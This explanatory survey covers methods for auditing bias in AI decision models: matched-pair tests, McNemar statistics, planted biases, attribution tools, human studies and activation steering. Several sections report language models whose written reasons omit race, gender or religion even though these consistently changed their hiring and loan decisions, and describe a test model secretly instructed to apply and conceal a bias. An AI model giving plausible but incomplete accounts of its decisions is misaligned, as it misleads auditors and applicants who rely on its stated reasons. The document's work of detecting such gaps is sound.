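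These comparisons can easily go wrong. In one follow-up, the researchers reworded the instructions, and Black candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But the Black names had by chance been assigned to weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under different names, the difference fell to 0.01.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A matched-pair test can check whether reading this reasoning is enough to find bias. If changing the name shifts decisions in a consistent direction but race and gender never appear in the stated reasons, the reasoning omits a factor that affected the decisions.

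Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and another language model to check the justifications that three models gave in settings where their decisions were biased, and found none that cited race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason, in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A few of these decisions may have changed by chance, but chance would not produce a consistent preference for the same groups.

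One pair of applications used the same résumé, for an IT specialist with a military background, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model's explanations for both listed long experience, leadership and an engineering degree, along with criticisms of the résumé's format and the lack of private-sector work. The model recommended interviewing Williams on the grounds that the core skills were transferable, but rejected Baker on the grounds that the same background might not put him in the top tier. Either explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

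Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written steps are more likely to contain what determined its answer when the model needs those steps to solve a difficult problem. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can reach a decision and then produce plausible reasons for it.

### An automatic search for unmentioned biases

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that proposes its own ideas, in these steps:

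1. A language model reads 30 sample applications, but not the decisions on them, and lists details that might sway a biased person.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it. A third model rejects ideas whose edits would change too much else. This eliminated 42% of them.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
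4. A further model reads the reasons in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of those responses cite the detail as a reason, the program drops the idea, because the model is mentioning it openly.
5. The program repeats the test on more applications until the result is clear, the idea looks hopeless or the applications run out.

The statistical method is McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both versions got the same decision. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 applications under a female and a male name. The decision is the same in 900 pairs. In 65 pairs only the woman is accepted, and in 35 only the man. If the name made no difference, each of these 100 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test therefore calculates

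z = (65 − 35) / √(65 + 35) = 3.0,

and a result at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. The acceptance rates differ by only 3 percentage points. If both were near 50%, the formula used on the pymetrics data, which treats the two groups as different people, would give a z of only 1.3. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between candidates.

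Because the program tests many ideas, Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit by the number of ideas. With 50 ideas, each result must have a p-value below 0.1%, and the example above would fail. The correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, which makes it stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg method, but the program will miss many small biases as a result.

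The 30% limit on mentions is a compromise, since the model that reads the reasons makes mistakes. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 sampled responses, and it tended to flag mentions where the humans found none. An explicit statement that a detail was "not a factor" counts as a mention, but merely repeating the detail does not.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 biases that the models did not mention, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points and a maximum of 6. All the gender biases favoured women, and all those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. A third of the published confidence intervals include zero, but they were calculated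 with a formula for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing of the applications and makes the intervals wider than necessary.

Some of the findings were new. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job didn't require it. Three models were more likely to approve loans for people who wrote flawless English, and two favoured a formal tone. These preferences could disadvantage recent immigrants or people with little schooling even if the same model favours minority names.

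Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, which had the same debts and income, on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

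Another applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. When he was described as Caucasian, Claude called the income inconsistent with his occupation and raised "potential fraud or misrepresentation". When he was described as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Doubting that a janitor earns that much is reasonable, but Claude showed bias by doing so only when he was Caucasian.

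Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models' did. One race-related detail appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. The program therefore dropped many ideas for Grok before or after testing them. It found no unmentioned biases in Grok's university admissions decisions, but this doesn't mean Grok was fair. In some admissions cases, Grok openly counted an applicant's background as a point in favour, and in some loan cases it noted the background but dismissed it as irrelevant. An auditor reading the reasons could at least notice the cases where background counted in an applicant's favour.

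To check the program, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to apply a bias and conceal it. The program found 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right each time. They also compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with a similar model that was not. The two models' reasoning left out about the same number of influences on their answers, so longer reasoning was not a more reliable account of those influences.

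### Biased reasons and biased answers

Reasons might still be useful if biased reasons usually came with biased answers. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using five small models and BBQ, a collection of questions designed to expose stereotypes. A typical question describes two people from different groups and something bad that happened, then asks who did it. Often the only correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

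A larger model judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for all 11 types of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.56. Even at 0.56, differences in the reasoning would account for less than a third of the variation in the answers.

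Both measures are crude, which probably lowers the correlation. A wrong answer can go against a stereotype or come from confusion, and the judge makes mistakes. The reasoning did influence the answers to some extent. When the researchers inserted unbiased reasoning that the same model had written, its answers generally improved, and biased reasoning made them worse. A biased explanation is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of bias in an explanation is only weak evidence that the model's answers are unbiased.

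Asking a model for reasons does not reliably make its decisions fairer either. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between groups widened slightly when models had to explain their decisions in two or three sentences, though some models improved and the overall change could have been due to chance.

### What a matched pair can miss

Keita and colleagues note that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a lower score for "Tamika" could be a reaction to perceived poverty. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names and treats its group labels as descriptions of what a name signals, not of anyone's true identity. Using many names keeps one unusual name from skewing the result, but it doesn't separate race from income if Black-sounding names as a class suggest lower incomes. The distinction may not matter much to an applicant, who gets the lower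 score either way, but it matters more to a developer who wants to fix the cause.

Changing one detail can also create an unlikely person. In Arcuschin and colleagues' religion example, the applicant had the Hispanic-sounding name Miguel Garcia and, in one version, a Hindu affiliation, so a model might react to the odd combination rather than to the religion. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes, but warn that the gaps they found measure how models react to strong cues, not how often real applicants suffer discrimination.

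Testers only find the biases they think to test for. The automatic search covers more of them, but only those a language model proposes, and the proposals vary. In five runs on the same loan applications with the same model, the program found a gender bias every time and a bias for ethnic minorities only twice. People can also add biases to the list themselves, and it would be sensible to include any that previous complaints have raised.

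An average can hide large effects in particular jobs, as it can in pooled hiring audits. If every changed decision favors women in office jobs and men in sales jobs, and there are equally many of each, McNemar's test statistic for all the pairs is zero. Gerszberg and colleagues found a milder case. One model recommended 89 cents in pay for women in consulting for every dollar it recommended for men, but the gap across all industries was under 3 cents. They had only five résumés per industry, so the consulting figure may be partly due to chance. With more data, Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women grew with an occupation's wages, from roughly 10% in lower-paid occupations to 15% in higher-paid ones. Arcuschin and colleagues tested only one kind of job, so their hiring results may not apply to others, such as nursing or driving.

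A test that covers many jobs can measure average bias well but still have too few pairs to measure bias in any one job. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for 6,006 real job postings, which is only four pairs per posting. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if the decision differs between the two versions in a fifth of pairs, a tester needs about 1,600 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points. An employer testing a model for one particular job would need about that many pairs for that job, and more if it tests several details at once.

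## Whether explanations reveal a planted bias

Arcuschin and colleagues could count how many of the hidden biases their search found because they had hidden the biases themselves. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which biases are there. If an explanation tool attributes part of a loan refusal to race, the tester can't tell whether the model used race or the tool made a mistake. An explanation that shows no sign of bias is just as hard to check. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a bias, which means deliberately training it into a test model.

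For a fair test, researchers have to confirm that the model learned the bias they added to its training data. Otherwise, they might fault an explanation tool for missing a bias the model doesn't have. They also need a comparison model trained without the planted bias, because a tool that flagged every model as biased would detect every planted bias. Some of the people who read the explanations should not know which bias to look for, since testers often don't know this in practice.

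### Hidden cues in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test on image classifiers. One model judged children's bone development from hand X-rays. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model could recognise those children by the tag alone. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. None of these cues concerns a protected group, but a hospital tag misleads a model much as a proxy can, because it predicts the label in the training data without being a good reason for the decision.

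To confirm that a model had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class they had linked with the cue. They considered a model biased if more than 85% of the images switched, and clean only if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and every class.

They then made heat maps with four attribution methods and compared the maps using an index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods when the cue was a tag.

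| Maps compared | A good tool would score | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model's map of a tagged image, and a map showing only the tag | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean model's map of a tagged image, and a map showing only the tag | Low | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Biased and clean models' maps of an untagged image | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

A tester who suspected the tag and looked at tagged images would see it highlighted. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. In the dog photographs, this highlighting was almost as strong as when the model used the tag, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model relied on it.

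The last row is for a tester who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this tester. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, because with three of the four methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar. But two clean models trained separately might also produce different maps, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag. When the cue was a blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even if the tester knew about it.

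A second kind of tool, TCAV, takes examples of a concept from the tester, such as hospital tags, and estimates how much that concept affects the model's predictions of a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the tester thought to check for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it also missed the blur. A third kind of tool ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It could point to the cue, but only if the tester started from an image that contained it.

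A first name on a CV is like the hospital tag because it is visible and anyone testing for discrimination would think to check it. The race signal in chest X-rays is more like the blur. Gichoya and colleagues could not find where in the image the signal was, even though they knew that their models could detect race.

### Signs that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations might contain signs of an unknown cue even if people don't notice them. For each cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes. Instead of asking people to read the explanations, they trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which came from biased models. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

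The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps, depending on the cue, about 80% to 89% with influential training images, and 71% to 74% with concepts. It did better than chance even on pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class linked with it, where it was right 59% to 69% of the time with heat maps and 71% to 86% with influential images.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores used by Adebayo and colleagues. They invented a perfect tool, which always highlighted whatever the model relied on, and a useless one, whose heat maps were pure noise. The useless tool scored 0.965 for known cues, close to the perfect tool's 1. Their own classifier separated the two much better, with an accuracy of 51% for noise and 82% for the perfect tool. Even a perfect tool can't reach 100%, because when a picture has no cue and belongs to another class,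 a biased model relies on the shape, just as a clean one does.

This shows that the information is there, but a tester with one suspect model could not extract it the same way. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as biased or clean, and all the biased ones had the same cue. A lender's auditor has no such collection. To build one, the auditor would have to know which bias to plant, and could then test for that bias directly.

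### Attributions and biased decisions about hate speech

Researchers can also get a right answer without planting anything, by using a matched-pair test to measure a model's bias. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, did this with models that decide whether online comments are toxic. They took comments that mentioned a group, replaced the group words with those for another group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and calculated

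unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |.

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives its answer for the original comment, and f(x′) is the probability it gives the same answer when the comment names a different group. The researchers then used 16 variants of attribution methods to estimate how much the group words contributed to each answer. If a method works, it should give those words large attributions in the comments where swapping them changes the probability most. The table shows the correlations for racial bias in BERT, an older language model the researchers trained for the task, and in Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model.

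| How the method measures a word's contribution | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the word and record the size of the change | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Alter the word's internal numbers slightly and record the size of the effect | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| The same, but average the positive and negative effects | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods tracked biased answers well in BERT and moderately in Qwen3-4B. Methods that recorded only the size of an effect usually did better than those that also had to get its direction right. SHAP did badly, although it is probably the tool an auditor of tabular data would try first.

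An explanation method can be good at finding bias even if it scores low on faithfulness, which is how well it identifies what the model really used. A common test of faithfulness is to mask the words with the largest attributions and see how far the model's confidence falls. On BERT, a method called DecompX did best on this test, with a score of 16.1, but its correlation with bias was only 0.40. The method with the highest correlation, 0.66, removes words and records the size of the change but not its direction. Its faithfulness score was just 0.8, almost the lowest of all, probably because ignoring direction mixes words that support the answer with words that oppose it, and masking both kinds together leaves the model's confidence about the same.

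Wang and colleagues point out that the two tests measure different things. The faithfulness test can delete any word in a comment, while the bias test replaces only the group words. A tool's good record on general faithfulness is therefore a weak reason to trust it in a bias audit.

The effect of removing a group word predicts the effect of swapping it, which is not very surprising because the two experiments are so similar. A tester who has a list of group words can usually do the swap directly. The researchers also tried to identify the fairest of several versions of a model from the attributions to group words, but no method did this reliably. Swapping the words in a separate sample of comments was more reliable, and for the general-purpose models it ranked the versions perfectly. It also often took less computation.

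Attributions may have an advantage when the list of group words is incomplete. In one experiment, researchers looked only at attributions to pronouns such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The shorter list made little difference to how well the attributions tracked bias.

Attributions to group words identified biased answers much better than asking a language model did. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its 4,000 answers as influenced by racial bias. Swapping the group words changed its confidence in those answers by an average of 0.07 percentage points, compared with 2.59 points for the answers it classed as unbiased. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better on the same answers, with an average change of 4.42 points for the 399 it flagged and 2.35 for the rest. Flagging the half of the answers with the largest attributions to group words gave averages of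 5.02 points for the flagged answers and 0.09 for the rest. Some of that difference may only reflect the model's confidence, because small changes in the text have little effect on answers that are nearly certain.

A developer can also train a model to have low attributions for group words, which could reduce the bias or merely hide it. Wang and colleagues trained BERT this way and repeated their test. Explanations based on removing words still revealed bias about as well as before. Those based on attention, the weight the model gives each word internally, became much worse at revealing it, especially when the training had targeted attention itself. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer used an explanation tool during training and, if so, choose a different kind for the audit.

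### How developers code age and race

In tabular data, attributions to a protected attribute also depend on how the developer recorded it. Hwang and colleagues made the SHAP value for one person's age much smaller by sorting ages into bands. They also tested ordinary ways of coding age and race on census records of 46,144 people in Virginia. For each one, they trained a new model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and ranked the inputs by their SHAP values.

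Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings of input importance. The rankings can be that long because the researchers split inputs such as occupation into a separate column for each category. If age was a person's most important input when the model had exact ages, it often dropped three to five places when the model had age bands instead. Age tended to look more important when there were more bands. The changes were much larger for some age bands than for others.

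The researchers then coded race as one group against everyone else. The average importance of race fell whichever group they singled out. When they coded race as white or not white, the average fell only slightly, but the share of people for whom race was the most important input dropped sharply.

Some of these shifts probably reflect real changes in how much the model relies on age. A model that gets five age bands can't use age as precisely as one that gets exact ages, so it may rely on age less. In the earlier example of one person's age, the model stayed the same, so the coding changed only the explanation. Either way, a regulator can't fairly compare two lenders by where age comes in their SHAP rankings unless both coded age the same way.

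### Three checks on the same planted bias

If the model doesn't receive the protected attribute, the tester can look for traces of it in the attributions to other inputs. Mougan and colleagues' inspector predicts people's group from those attributions. They compared it with inspectors that used only the inputs, which amounts to a data check, or only the model's predictions, which is a form of outcome check. They used synthetic data, so they knew which models were biased.

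The dataset described 10,000 invented people, each with three inputs. The first two were unrelated to group. The third was a proxy, correlated with a hidden trait that determined the group. People with a positive value for that trait belonged to one group and everyone else to the other. One model learned an outcome that depended on all three inputs, so it used the proxy. The other learned an outcome that depended only on the first two, so it had no reason to use the proxy. A good test should find bias in the first model but not in the second, even though both have the same inputs.

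A simplified version gives exact answers. Suppose that each model just adds up the inputs it uses, that all the inputs follow the same bell curve, and that the proxy's correlation with the hidden trait is 0.5. If r is the correlation between the trait and the number that the inspector uses to guess, the inspector's score, where 0.5 is guesswork, is

1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2).

An inspector that sees the inputs can use the proxy itself, so r is 0.5. The biased model's predictions mix the proxy with two unrelated inputs, which lowers r to 0.5/√3, or 0.29.

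| What the inspector sees | Model that uses the proxy | Model that ignores the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Predictions | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Attributions | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The inputs contain a proxy whichever model the lender uses, so the data check wrongly flags the fair model as biased. Checking either the predictions or the attributions gives the right result for both models, but the attributions give a stronger signal for the biased one. Mougan and colleagues found the same pattern with boosted trees as they varied the strength of the proxy. A fourth inspector, which used both the inputs and the predictions, raised the same false alarm as the one that used only the inputs.

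A model can get a high score and still do little harm. Suppose the biased model gave the proxy a tenth of the weight it gave the other inputs. The attributions would still score 0.73, because dividing every value of the proxy by ten doesn't change how well the proxy predicts group. The predictions would score 0.52, and the two groups would get almost the same decisions. So the test on attributions can reveal that a model uses a proxy, but the tester still needs an outcome check to find out how much difference the proxy makes.

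The inspector can also help identify the proxy, since it has to rely on the proxy's attributions to predict the group. But the size of the inspector's coefficient on those attributions can mislead. In the linear case that Mougan and colleagues work out, this coefficient gets larger as the model's own weight on the proxy gets smaller.

On US census data, the inspectors given attributions scored higher than those given predictions at telling racial groups apart. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented data, because nobody knows how biased the census model was. The test needs a record of people's groups but not of what later happened to them. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, therefore proposes it for models already in use, where the true outcomes may not be known for years.

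### Would people reject the biased model?

An inspector works on thousands of attributions at once, but a person usually sees one explanation at a time. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants that the model might rely on misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings for a biased model.

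| Explanation shown | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept test tended to reject the biased model. The explanations had some effect even without a warning, as the median rating fell from 4 to 3. People who saw heat maps rated a clean model 4, so they may have noticed that something was wrong with the biased one. Those who saw influential images rated both models 3, so their lower ratings may reflect general caution.

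### A lending model biased against women

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, planted a bias closer to the lender's case. They took about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a website for small loans, and assigned each borrower an invented gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They gave one model the applicant's gender and gave others the applicant's college instead, which was a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges.

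The study used answers from 350 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant predicted whether ten applicants would repay on time while seeing the model's prediction for each one. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to that prediction. Every set of ten had five women and five men, and the model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay, an impact ratio of 0.67. The participants then read a disclosure about the model and judged ten more applicants.

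When the model used gender, the bar charts exposed the bias, and participants who saw them agreed less that the model was fair, by 0.89 points on the rating scale. The charts made no significant difference to this rating when the model used college.

In both cases, however, the charts made people's decisions less equal. The approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower with charts when the model used gender and 7 points lower when it used college, while the rate for men did not change significantly. Participants' written comments suggest this happened because people without charts relied on their own opinions of the colleges, while some people with charts adopted the model's view. One of them wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

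Accuracy also rose, by 4 points with gender and 2 with college, but the researchers measured it against estimated outcomes that included the planted link between gender and repayment. Participants who went along with the bias therefore counted as right more often. A manager who compared staff decisions with biased records could likewise see accuracy rise and wrongly conclude that the explanations were helping.

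### What disclosure changed

In their first disclosure, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. In the second, they also showed some participants in the college version how strongly each college was associated with women. The table shows how the impact ratio of participants' decisions changed.

| Change | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
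| Adding charts, before any disclosure | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias, without charts | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias and the link with colleges, without charts | – | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with charts | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias and the link with colleges, with charts | – | +0.16 |
| Charts and full disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Both figures in the first row are statistically significant, and so are the gains of 0.10 and 0.16 in the college version. The disclosures contain the information that an outcome check and a data check would produce. People who had this information along with the charts approved more women from the colleges that the model marked down.

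But the last row shows no significant difference between people who had both the charts and the disclosures and people who had neither. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm the charts caused. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the combination helps people recognise a bias but not correct it, and they don't recommend it to anyone whose main aim is fairer decisions.

Even the gains from disclosure are uncertain. All participants read about the bias after judging the first ten applicants and before judging the next ten. There was no comparison group that judged the next ten without reading about it, so some of the change could come from practice, or from participants realising what the researchers were interested in. Some participants also forgot which colleges were for women, and others noticed the bias but still gave a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreeing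 with the model. One participant trusted the model anyway because "An AI is usually better than a professional let alone an amateur like me."

In every version of the experiment, participants still made fairer decisions than the model would have made alone, but the charts reduced this advantage. People who trusted AI more in general made less equal decisions in the first round and were worse at noticing the bias through colleges. The link between trust and unequal decisions faded after the disclosures.

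### Overriding the model in the wrong cases

People who notice bias and stop trusting a model may still choose the wrong decisions to override. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected attributes made a model seem less fair. People who thought the model was unfair overrode it more often, even when this made the outcome less equal.

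In the lending experiment, the model approves two of five women and three of five men. A suspicious participant who reverses one refusal of a woman raises the impact ratio from 0.67 to 1, while one who reverses an approval of a woman lowers it to 0.33. Both count as one override, so counting how often staff disagree with a model can't show whether they are correcting its bias.

Explanations may also have a lasting effect. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by a different Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after they could no longer see the model's predictions.

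### Clearer charts and lower trust

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that the explanation charts people understood best reduced trust in a biased model, although companies often hope explanations will increase it. They ran several studies with 818 non-experts in total, using charts from five tools, including SHAP and LIME. Participants answered questions about what the model would decide and which inputs mattered most, then said whether the model was fair and how far they would trust it with loan decisions. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less, largely because they were more likely to see it as biased.

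To test whether the charts caused this, the researchers changed the charts' design. People detected bias better when the charts stated the inputs' effects explicitly instead of leaving readers to work them out, but the effect was small, with a standardised difference of 0.22. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone with the more explicit chart would do better than someone with the less explicit one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the design made no difference.

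Lower trust is the right response to a biased model, so this result favors the clearer charts. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 on the same scale, but changing the chart to make an equally biased model look less biased also raised it, by 0.19. The chart change hardly affected how well people understood the model. A company could therefore gain trust by redesigning its explanations without changing the model. A survey showing that customers understand and trust a model is thus poor evidence that the model is fair.

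The explanations people find easiest to read are not always the most useful. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues asked six people to use different explanations to rate how biased a model's answers were for 48 comments. The correlation between their ratings and the measured unfairness was only 0.12 with the explanations they found easiest to interpret, compared with 0.40 with attention, which they found hardest. Six people are too few to settle which tool is best, but four of them agreed that bias was easier to find when the explanations showed only how much each word mattered, and not which way it pushed the answer.

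### How far crowd workers stand in for auditors

Most participants in these experiments had little or no experience of testing models. That is reasonable for the lending task, since Goyal and colleagues chose small loans partly because ordinary people make such decisions. They acknowledge that the results may differ for experts or when more is at stake. A loan officer has more experience than the participants and can face consequences for a bad decision, but like them sees one applicant at a time, next to a model's recommendation. The finding that explanations increase agreement with a biased model is therefore a serious warning for staff who work this way, even if the size of the effect may differ.

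Results from crowd workers are weaker evidence about auditors. An auditor is looking for bias, can compare thousands of decisions, and can look up which colleges admit only women. Participants in the first round of the lending experiment saw only ten applicants and had no reason to think about fairness, so they probably missed the proxy more often than a professional would.

The participants recruited by Adebayo and colleagues are the closest to professional testers, because about half had trained a model. Many still failed to reject a biased model after being warned about misleading cues, though the medians combine experienced and inexperienced participants. The participants had only the explanations and the model's predictions. A professional could also have added the suspected cue to some images and rerun the model, as the researchers did to confirm the bias.

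## Measurements inside language models

Someone who has a model's files can read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, and change them while the model runs. This allows tests beyond studying the model's explanations or rerunning it on altered inputs.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, and the list is often a few thousand numbers long. A single number rarely matches a concept a person would recognise, but a weighted combination of the numbers may track one, such as sex, race or skill. Researchers call such a combination a direction, because they treat each list of numbers as a point in space.

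### Finding a direction and testing it

To find a direction, a tester writes two sets of texts that differ in the concept, averages the model's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for texts by experts and (2, −2) for texts by beginners. The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

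To score a new text, the tester multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A text with activations (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. The experts' average score is 4.6 and the beginners' is −0.4, so this text looks more like an expert's.

The score shows that the activations carry information about expertise, but the model might not use it. To find out, the tester can add a multiple of the direction to the activations, which is called steering, and watch the output. If adding the expert direction makes a model's answers more technical and subtracting it makes them simpler, the direction can affect the answers. A large enough change in any direction can disturb a model, so a careful tester also tries random vectors of the same length.

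### What three models computed about their users

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) applied this method to Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, three small models that anyone can download. They used sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" to find a direction for expertise. They then gave the models 2,000 questions that people in 20 occupations might ask at work, each followed by a detail about the user, such as being a woman or having a low income.

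They measured the expertise score at the end of that detail and the reading level of the model's answer. Reading level was the average of two standard formulas:

Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Dale–Chall = 15.79 × (share of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

The expertise score matched expectations in several checks. For nearly all the occupations, it was higher when the user's stated job fitted the question, and it was higher for adults than for children. Steering towards expertise also raised the reading level of the answers.

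But the score changed with details that should not matter, such as the user's race or income. In Gemma-2-2B it was higher for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B it was high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the differences did not simply follow familiar stereotypes. Stating a relevant occupation tended to shrink the differences in two of the models but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

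The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but users who said they had a high income got more complex answers in most occupations. This income gap appeared only after instruction tuning, a form of alignment training.

Equal reading levels don't show that the models treated users equally, because two answers can be equally hard to read even if one gives worse advice. The answers also vary from one run to the next, while the expertise score is always the same for a given prompt, so small differences are easier to detect inside the model than in its output.

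### Steering hiring decisions

Fuentes and Mueller also steered the models while the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. They used the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks and again varied the names. The table gives the share of candidates hired.

| Model | Expertise subtracted | No steering | Expertise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
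| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Subtracting expertise lowered the hiring rate in all three models. Adding it made no difference in Gemma-2-9B and could make little difference in Llama, where the hiring rate was already close to 100%.

Llama also often rejected candidates with higher expertise scores than those it hired, so the expertise direction did not explain its ordinary choices. A strong push along that direction could still change its decisions. Steering Llama with directions for collaboration and adaptability changed its hiring rate too. The directions for most work-related qualities were very similar, so the "expertise" direction may partly represent a good overall impression.

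Showing hidden discrimination in hiring would require evidence that a candidate's name changes the expertise score and that the score changes the decision. Steering supports only the second claim. The paper's main text says that the internal signals differed between groups in the hiring task, but its appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores or hiring rates. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average expertise scores of Black and white men and women ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The evidence for hidden differences therefore comes from the workplace questions, not the hiring task.

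### Bias, risk or neither

Fuentes and Mueller count it as bias if an irrelevant trait affects a model's internal estimate of someone's abilities, even if the output stays the same. Algorithmic bias usually refers to outputs, so an internal difference would not count unless it affected them.

Hidden associations may still be a risk. Fuentes and Mueller argue that hostile prompts or further training can bring back behaviour that developers trained a model to suppress, and might do the same for these associations, but they did not test this. The best support comes from Karvonen and Marks, who found that the models they tested treated groups almost equally in simple prompts but not in realistic ones.

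Karvonen and Marks also looked inside the models for warning signs of bias. When more features related to race or gender influenced a model's decisions in simple prompts, the model seemed to develop larger gaps in realistic ones. But they had few models and many possible ways to analyse them, so they worried that the pattern might be due to chance. When they tried to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

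Internal differences can also be harmless, as when a model uses information about a person's sex to choose the right pronoun. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) shows that the amount of demographic information in a model is a poor guide to how much its predictions depend on that information. Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from the activations of medical image models, retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left, and measured how much worse it became at ranking ill patients above healthy ones. On a collection of eye photographs called PAPILA, the model DINOv2 contained less information about age than RETFound, yet its ranking score fell further, by 0.090 compared with 0.057.

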